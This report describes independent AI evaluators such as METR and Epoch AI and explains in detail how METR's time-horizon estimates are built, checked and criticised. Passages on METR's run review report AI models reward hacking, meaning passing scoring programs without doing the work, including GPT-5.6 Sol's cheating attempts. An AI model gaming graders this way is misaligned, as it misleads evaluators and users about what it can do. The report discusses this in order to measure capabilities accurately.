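# Research that AI evaluation organizations publish on their own initiative

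## What evaluators publish without a developer's commission

AI evaluators are organizations outside the AI developers that measure what AI systems can do or what risks they pose. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also test their own models and publish many of the results at release, so evaluators give everyone else a second measurement. The best-known evaluators are the nonprofits METR and Epoch AI.

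In self-initiated research, an evaluator chooses, runs and publishes a study without any developer's commission or approval. This differs from access-based testing, where a developer gives the evaluator access to a model, usually before release, and the two agree on what the evaluator may see and publish.

### Testing on a developer's terms

When testing depends on access from the developer, the developer decides whether it happens. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, companies may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are more critical of this arrangement in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which says that companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who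 pays and what the public sees, because they hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators receive only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot look inside it.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the model before release, along with the raw text of its step-by-step reasoning and reports of incidents inside the company. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the test. METR (2026) wrote that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also wrote that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

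Terms vary between exercises. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the joint report, but each could redact its own non-public information or leave silently before approving any of that information for publication, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms can stop evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. This effect is hard for readers to spot because leads that an evaluator had to drop do not appear in the final text.

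### Research that needs nobody's permission

When evaluators do research on their own initiative, they use models already on sale or free to download, satellite images, building permits, and study participants, who are often paid. All of these are available to anyone with enough time and money.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve marked "Partnership" and three marked "No company involvement". The three reports without company involvement concern Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, which their developers had released for others to run. Self-initiated work is more common than this count suggests, because most of it does not consist of reports on single models.

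Some self-initiated projects also draw on access that developers provide. METR keeps a running graph of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In November 2025, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the graph on the same day it published a partnership report on that model, so at least some of the points drew on access-based testing. The series still counts as self-initiated because METR chose the measure and the tasks and applies the same publication rule to every model. Under that rule, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

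### METR and Epoch AI

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. METR studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, "to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them". Its main self-initiated outputs are the time-horizon graph and a randomized trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It has also surveyed people about real-world automation and worked with Epoch AI to build MirrorCode, a test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR describes both projects in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. In its newest large publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty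 and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR reports in its *Updates* that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models. Its stated purpose is "to help people understand what is happening in AI from a neutral perspective". METR concentrates on what agents can do, while Epoch AI also tracks the resources that go into them. It maintains public databases of AI models, chips, computing clusters and data centers, and works out the size and progress of the data centers from satellite and permit data. It also runs a public hub of test results, and since October 2025 it has published the Epoch Capabilities Index, which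 combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Its output for 2025 included 38 short data analyses and 14 reports and papers, from a staff of 21 (Epoch AI, 2026).

Not all of Epoch AI's work is self-initiated. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, its best-known mathematics test, and Google DeepMind commissioned its report on where AI might stand in 2030. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paid work for xAI and Anthropic. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over whatever it can publish. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, said the organization was considering testing unreleased models but feared that non-disclosure agreements would keep it from sharing what it learned. A method that Epoch AI developed in a paper for Google DeepMind later helped it launch the Capabilities Index on its own initiative.

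Stanford University's AI Index compiles data on AI into a yearly report. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has set up a program that scores models on "blind" test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Unlike METR and Epoch AI, the two government bodies answer to a state, but they also measure AI from outside the companies.

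### Choosing the question and showing the data

Research that an evaluator publishes on its own initiative can lead the public, officials and developers to trust what it says, which access to developers' models alone cannot do.

One reason to publish without a commission is that the evaluator picks the question. A pre-release test checks whether one model is safe enough to ship. METR's trial tested whether AI tools make skilled programmers faster, and found that tools from early 2025 made them slower. Companies selling coding tools had little reason to commission that study. Evaluators can also choose to compare companies. In its pilot with four developers, METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, but its time-horizon graph puts rival companies' models on one scale, so readers can see which is ahead.

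The developer also has no say in the text. When METR assessed AI's effect on research at Anthropic, by contrast, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR publishes the raw data and analysis code behind its time horizons, so skeptics can refit the curves and check whether the trend holds. Some of METR's tasks and most FrontierMath problems are private, because a test loses its value once its answers can end up in a model's training data. This makes it harder for outsiders to rerun the experiments than to redo the analysis.

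Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to publish self-initiated research, but they still depend on developers for access to the models they study. Those who work only with released models cannot examine stronger ones that a company may already be using internally, and cannot read incident logs. Companies can also restrict the testing of released models. AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers' accounts, according to Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may also face legal threats.

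### Terms that recur in the findings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a fixed way of scoring them. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, consists of 50 research-level mathematics problems, two of them public. By January 2026, AI models had together solved 17 of the 48 private problems. METR calls its collection of tasks a task suite. A benchmark reaches saturation when strong models solve nearly all of it, leaving too few hard tasks to tell those models apart.

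A human baseline is a skilled person's recorded time or score on the same task as the AI. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI, and times them. Where several people finish a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the baseline is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average would be two and a half.

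METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If researchers repeated the measurement many times with fresh samples of tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The estimate is imprecise, since the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower. The interval also reflects only uncertainty from chance, not from choices such as how to score cheating. METR had scored the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and when it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours.

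Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. With a doubling time of four months, a time horizon of one hour becomes two hours after four months, four after eight and eight after a year. METR earlier estimated a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put the faster pace of recent models at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 11, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64.

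Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, then correcting for the time when chips are idle or waiting for data. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the run achieves half that speed, training compute is about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though any of these factors can be wrong and their errors multiply.

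### The kinds of evidence

Evaluators publish very different kinds of research on their own initiative. They test models directly, using timed task suites and open-ended assignments that people judge. They study people who work with AI through randomized trials, surveys and records of real use. They also compile datasets on the industry's compute, costs and data centers, and capability indexes that combine scores from many benchmarks, including some scores that developers reported themselves.

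These studies often support a narrower claim than their headline numbers, and occasionally the real effect may be larger than the one measured. When METR repeated its productivity trial with newer tools, some developers declined to take part or held back certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concluded that the true gain was probably larger than the trial's data suggested.

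## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can do

METR calculates a model's time horizon from how long skilled people took to complete a set of tasks and how often the model succeeded at the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and a score on one can't be converted into a score on another. Measuring tasks in minutes of human work puts an easy test from 2019 and a hard one from 2025 on the same scale.

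### Choosing the tasks

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. METR took 97 of them from HCAST, its own collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research-engineering problems that all count as eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66 for this project. Each takes a person at most 30 seconds, so the suite can be used to measure what models from before 2023 could do.

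In one three-second task, the model has to pick out which of four file names is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer). In a one-minute task, it has to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to make a program for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster on graphics chips without changing what the program does.

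A program scores all of these tasks, because grading around a thousand runs per model by hand would take far too long. The suite therefore leaves out work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

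Many tasks are variations on a theme, and METR groups these into families. In a note on its statistical model, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in 80 families. To keep a large family from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of four, each task has a weight of one half, so the whole family counts as two tasks.

### Timing skilled people

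For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by hired professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. The professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks and in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts. A two-hour rating means that the people who succeeded took about two hours, regardless of how many gave up or got it wrong. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human times, so its researchers estimated the length.

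Psychologists who design exams usually estimate how hard a question is from test-takers' right and wrong answers, a method called item response theory. METR borrows the mathematics but sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes people. This makes the result easy to interpret, as long as tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

Tasks that take people longer are, on average, harder for AI models. Kwa and colleagues plotted models' success rates against the logarithm of the time people needed, and a straight line accounted for about four-fifths of the variation. Different models also tended to solve the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, which makes it reasonable to place tasks on a single scale of difficulty. But two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

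### Running the models and checking for cheating

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it work on a computer, METR puts it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, returns the result of each action and prompts it for the next action. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then measures the model on a separate, larger set.

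METR now runs each model six times on every task, down from about eight in the 2025 paper, with a limit on time and on tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). METR says this should in principle take a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks turn out to need repair.

METR then looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score without doing the work, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several reviewers decide which runs to rescore. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. These decisions can affect the result more than any other part of the procedure, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

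Finally, METR turns every run into a success or a failure. Some scoring programs give only a pass or a fail. For those that give a number, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On HCAST tasks the pass mark is the target score that people were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Fitting the curve

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the probability of success from a task's length:

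P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR estimates h and β for the model. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

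The formula is easier to grasp as odds. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (h/t)<sup>β</sup>. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. Setting the probability to any chosen value p and solving for t gives the horizon at that level of reliability:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

If a model has h = 120 minutes and β = 1, its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, because 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25 and a quarter of 120 is 30. Its 20% time horizon is 480 minutes, because 1/0.2 − 1 is 4.

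| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 67% |
| 120 minutes | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 33% |
| 480 minutes | 20% |

A second model with the same h but β = 0.5 would have a much flatter curve. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of seven and a half minutes or less, and 20% of the time on tasks of 32 hours. The two models would have the same 50% horizon but differ greatly in how reliable they were on short tasks. METR therefore also publishes the 80% horizon. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

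In principle the formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is about 73 seconds for the first model. METR does not publish this figure because measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and because a few broken tasks could change the answer.

METR uses a bootstrap to put a confidence interval around a model's horizon, h. It resamples its own data at random (first task families, then tasks within them, then runs), refits the curve, and repeats this 10,000 times to see how much h varies. Most of the variation comes from which tasks are drawn. A sample of easier tasks raises every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

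The curve is a simplification. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between their shortest tasks and the HCAST tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dispute the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

### The result of March 2025

The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025 under the title *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The leading model at the time was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The current version adds OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. GPT-2, at the other end of the graph, had a horizon of two seconds.

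Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 12 models that had been at the frontier between 2019 and 2025. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon gave a similar doubling time of 204 days. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one.

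There were already signs of a faster pace. The doubling time for models from 2024 alone was 143 days. The o3 model was also well above the long-run trend, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time if that trend still held.

To see what had improved, METR's researchers read through failed runs by two OpenAI models, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the later o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, compared with two of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not fully comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and so failed on harder ones.

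### How models outgrew the suite

Over the following year, the readings moved up toward the longest tasks that METR had.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4 hours 50 minutes |
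| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, opens with the Opus 4.5 figure. METR changed the suite in January 2026, so the last row is not strictly comparable with those above it. The record is also incomplete because METR has limited staff and sometimes skips a release. In May 2026, its page listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

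In January, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reported that this made recent estimates noticeably tighter. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated lengths for the other 26.

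In February, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the specific number literally, because the suite had so few very long tasks and the benchmark was already nearly saturated. The top of METR's interval is more than 12 times the bottom. Models would need more than a year to cover that gap even if the length of tasks they can do doubled every four months.

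The intervals widen so much because the tasks barely distinguish between models with long horizons. If all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 67% of them, or about 21, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve 80%, or about 25. That difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. Shorter tasks hardly help, because the two models would solve 94% and 97% of the one-hour tasks.

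In its progress report for that winter, METR (2026) already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. By April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite contained tasks longer than that, but too few of them. The following month, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 16 hours, but the top of its confidence interval was far above.

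### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, which METR calls TH2. The new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The update also includes open-ended assignments that call for judgment, and models did worse on these.

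Kinniment and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. That doubling time is roughly half the 2025 figure.

At that speed, the tasks in the original suite would soon be too short. The longest HCAST task in it takes a person 30 hours. If a leading model's horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time would put its successors at around 70 hours by mid-November, close to two working weeks. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement, but it shows how much longer METR's tasks had to become within one year.

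Growing time horizons also make it impractical for METR to time people on every task. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, a suite that is adequate up to 16 hours will need tasks of 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. About half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful attempts at one 160-hour task would require about six attempts in total, or more than 900 hours if everyone worked to the end. METR spent 2,529 hours timing people for the entire 2025 suite.

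For tasks this long, METR therefore relies on estimates of how long people would need, and errors in those estimates can distort the growth rate as well as the time horizons. If METR overestimated every task by a factor of two, all horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same. If it overestimated only the new, long tasks, the newest models would look stronger while the older ones' horizons stayed the same. If that overestimate grew to a factor of two over a single year, it would add one false doubling to the 3.3 real ones and make a true doubling time of 3.6 months look like 2.8. Underestimating the new tasks would hide some of the progress.

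The second half of the paper's title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because of the loss of a reliable human baseline. Long tasks are also expensive to write and check, and the estimate of a model's horizon becomes uncertain again once it approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

### What the number does not mean

A time horizon of two hours describes how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not how long an AI works unattended. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model could also run all night on a task well beyond its horizon and still fail.

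GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance of success on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Running such a model repeatedly on a two-hour job therefore helps little if the job is one it always fails.

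The 50% is a success rate on METR's tasks, not a share of anyone's job. Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. A model with a horizon of many hours in programming may have a horizon of minutes in another field.

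The human times also come from people who are new to the project, working on self-contained tasks with written instructions. This makes the comparison fair to the AI, which has not seen the project either, but the tasks take longer than they would for an insider. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the staff's times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour task in METR's suite would take someone who knew the project well 7 to 24 minutes.

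Most jobs also include talking to colleagues, deciding what is worth doing and producing work that no program can grade. A longer horizon on METR's tasks is good evidence that AI has become better at well-specified technical work, but weaker evidence that it has become better at these other parts of a job. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

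## How firm the time-horizon estimates are

METR's time horizons can mislead readers in two ways. The estimates may be inaccurate, because METR has few tasks or because the curve fits them poorly. Even an accurate estimate may measure something narrower than readers suppose. Critics often conflate these problems, but different evidence bears on each, and METR's own staff have published a good deal of it.

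### Changing the curve

On March 20, 2026, METR published a test of its own modeling assumptions. Earlier that month it had corrected a fitting error, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and it wanted to know which other modeling choices mattered as much. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and so had the fewest tasks it couldn't do. Those tasks help constrain a model's fitted curve.

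The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and the fitting procedure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Failing a task that the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success adds a penalty of −ln(0.001), or about 6.9 points, compared with 3.0 points if the curve gave it 95%. A shallower curve reduces these penalties, so the procedure produces one. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to pull the curve down at long task lengths, the shallower curve also crosses 50% at a longer task length.

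METR measured this effect by refitting the curve as though Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. That hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways of relating task length to success, from curves with fatter tails to a rolling average. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then fitted each curve with one family of tasks left out and tested it on that family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, so the data are probably too thin to support a separate slope for each.

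### A handful of tasks

The selection of tasks affects the estimates more than the choice of fitted curve does. METR recalculated the horizons without the suite's public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total (34 of 228). Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research-engineering problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems of this type, which ask for a program or a model to be made faster or better. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can change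 a model's horizon substantially. Even if all of those successes were legitimate, four problems accounted for most of a difference of nearly five hours.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a task takes people as an exact number, though it often comes from one or two people or from a researcher's guess. By comparing repeated attempts at the same task, METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For researchers' guesses, the factor is four. A task that takes four hours could easily enter the data as a 90-minute task or a 12-hour one.

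Errors in the recorded task times don't cancel out at the top of the range. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there partly because the person timed was slow or the estimate was too high, so most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's records show. This would make the time-horizon estimates for the strongest models too high.

METR tried two corrections. One was to count every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The other was to add more random error to the human times, measure how much the horizons grew, and extrapolate backward to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% on average, but METR could not rule out a true effect anywhere between zero and 60%.

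| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and human times corrected | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the famous chart hides how wide such intervals are. The critics had also accused METR of ignoring Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, but withdrew this when they learned that METR had tested both and found no difference.

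Some corrections raise the time-horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, also takes account of failed human attempts. Someone who gives up on a task after three hours would probably need longer than that to finish it, but METR's method discards the attempt. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limitations that it had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. The right adjustment may therefore be smaller.

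ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a model that METR puts at 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

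### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Even a well-estimated horizon could be a poor guide to AI ability if the time a task takes humans doesn't reflect how hard it is for AI. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects to ranking tasks by human time and to the confidence people draw from it. Nguyen and Fithian made that objection measurable.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their main statistical model gives each task a difficulty θ and each AI an ability α, and the chance of success is

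P(success) = σ(α − βθ)

Here β is the same for every AI. The estimate of a task's difficulty depends on AI models' results on it and on a function f that converts human time into expected difficulty. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data but never falls. Tasks in the same family can share a tendency to be harder or easier than f predicts.

They also account for the similarity between repeated runs. If runs were independent, an AI's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. In the data this happened in 83% of cases, so six runs provide much less information than six independent trials would.

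The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumed, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

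As a hypothetical example, suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and one fifth of a unit inside it. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so going from three minutes to 30, inside the flat stretch, takes about 0.7 units of extra ability, and going from 30 minutes to five hours, outside it, takes 3.3. An AI whose ability grew at a steady pace would make the first step five times as fast as the second.

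Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by fitting them on four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. The curves did better than METR's best logistic version on all 12 measures of prediction error. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the new estimates for some of those models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves are nearly the same as METR's.

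Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives METR some unexpected support. Their abilities α, rescaled to fit METR's axis, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart seems to be a good record of general ability on its suite, even where the labels in minutes are unreliable.

METR's original suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so what happens beyond that length is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer tasks, and f could flatten again or become steeper. Cotra also questions the unit. METR wants each task to be one coherent piece of work, but a month-long project divides fairly well among several people, and a project of several person-years nearly always should be divided. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably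 handled 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and a one-year horizon would be little more informative than a two-week one. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project is itself long and difficult. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

### Training on the kind of task that METR measures

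*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that developers can game the chart because few tasks decide a model's position on it. During 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from roughly one hour to four, and the paper counts only 14 tasks in that range in the original suite. METR has published a description of every HCAST task, which shows that most tasks in this range are machine learning problems or capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. A developer could buy or generate many similar problems and train on them. Solving one or two more of the 14 would raise the horizon noticeably.

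shash42 does not accuse any company of doing this to look good on the chart. Companies have commercial reasons to improve at exactly these skills, and OpenAI has openly targeted them in its Codex models. The topics also affect the results of models whose developers hold back. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and at none that take two to four hours, which pulled its horizon below an hour. There were only six of the longer tasks, mostly hacking contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model to hack.

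METR's check on public tasks does not settle this, because a developer can train on similar problems without seeing the originals. METR conceded much of the point in the January note. Any task a program can grade can also be used as a training exercise. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' own exercises, and it calls this hard.

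shash42 also argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve, because the trend reappears if one uses only each model's overall success rate. This part of the argument is weaker. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many different curves produce the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian note that the release dates play no part in fitting the horizons, so no choice of curve can make models improve on schedule. What the exercise does show is that a time horizon is largely a success rate translated into hours.

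Selective training may still explain part of the recent speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, a machine learning test that gives models no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

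### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested how far the trend extends by measuring it on existing benchmarks in other domains, with a method that needs less detailed data. In science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, much as in METR's own suite. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the AI operates programs and websites by looking at the screen. A model that could do 100-minute programming tasks could manage only one to two and a half minutes of that kind of work. METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception.

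The time-horizon measure fails for some kinds of work. On questions about videos, METR found little relationship between the time people needed and the AI's success, and it doubted whether a time horizon was meaningful there. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly follow the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and AI success, and METR does not know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time only weakly predicted AI success across many kinds of paid work.

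These differences help explain why models with a one-hour time horizon did not automate the tasks that take people an hour. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of email, which people still spend a lot of time writing even though most emails take far less than an hour.

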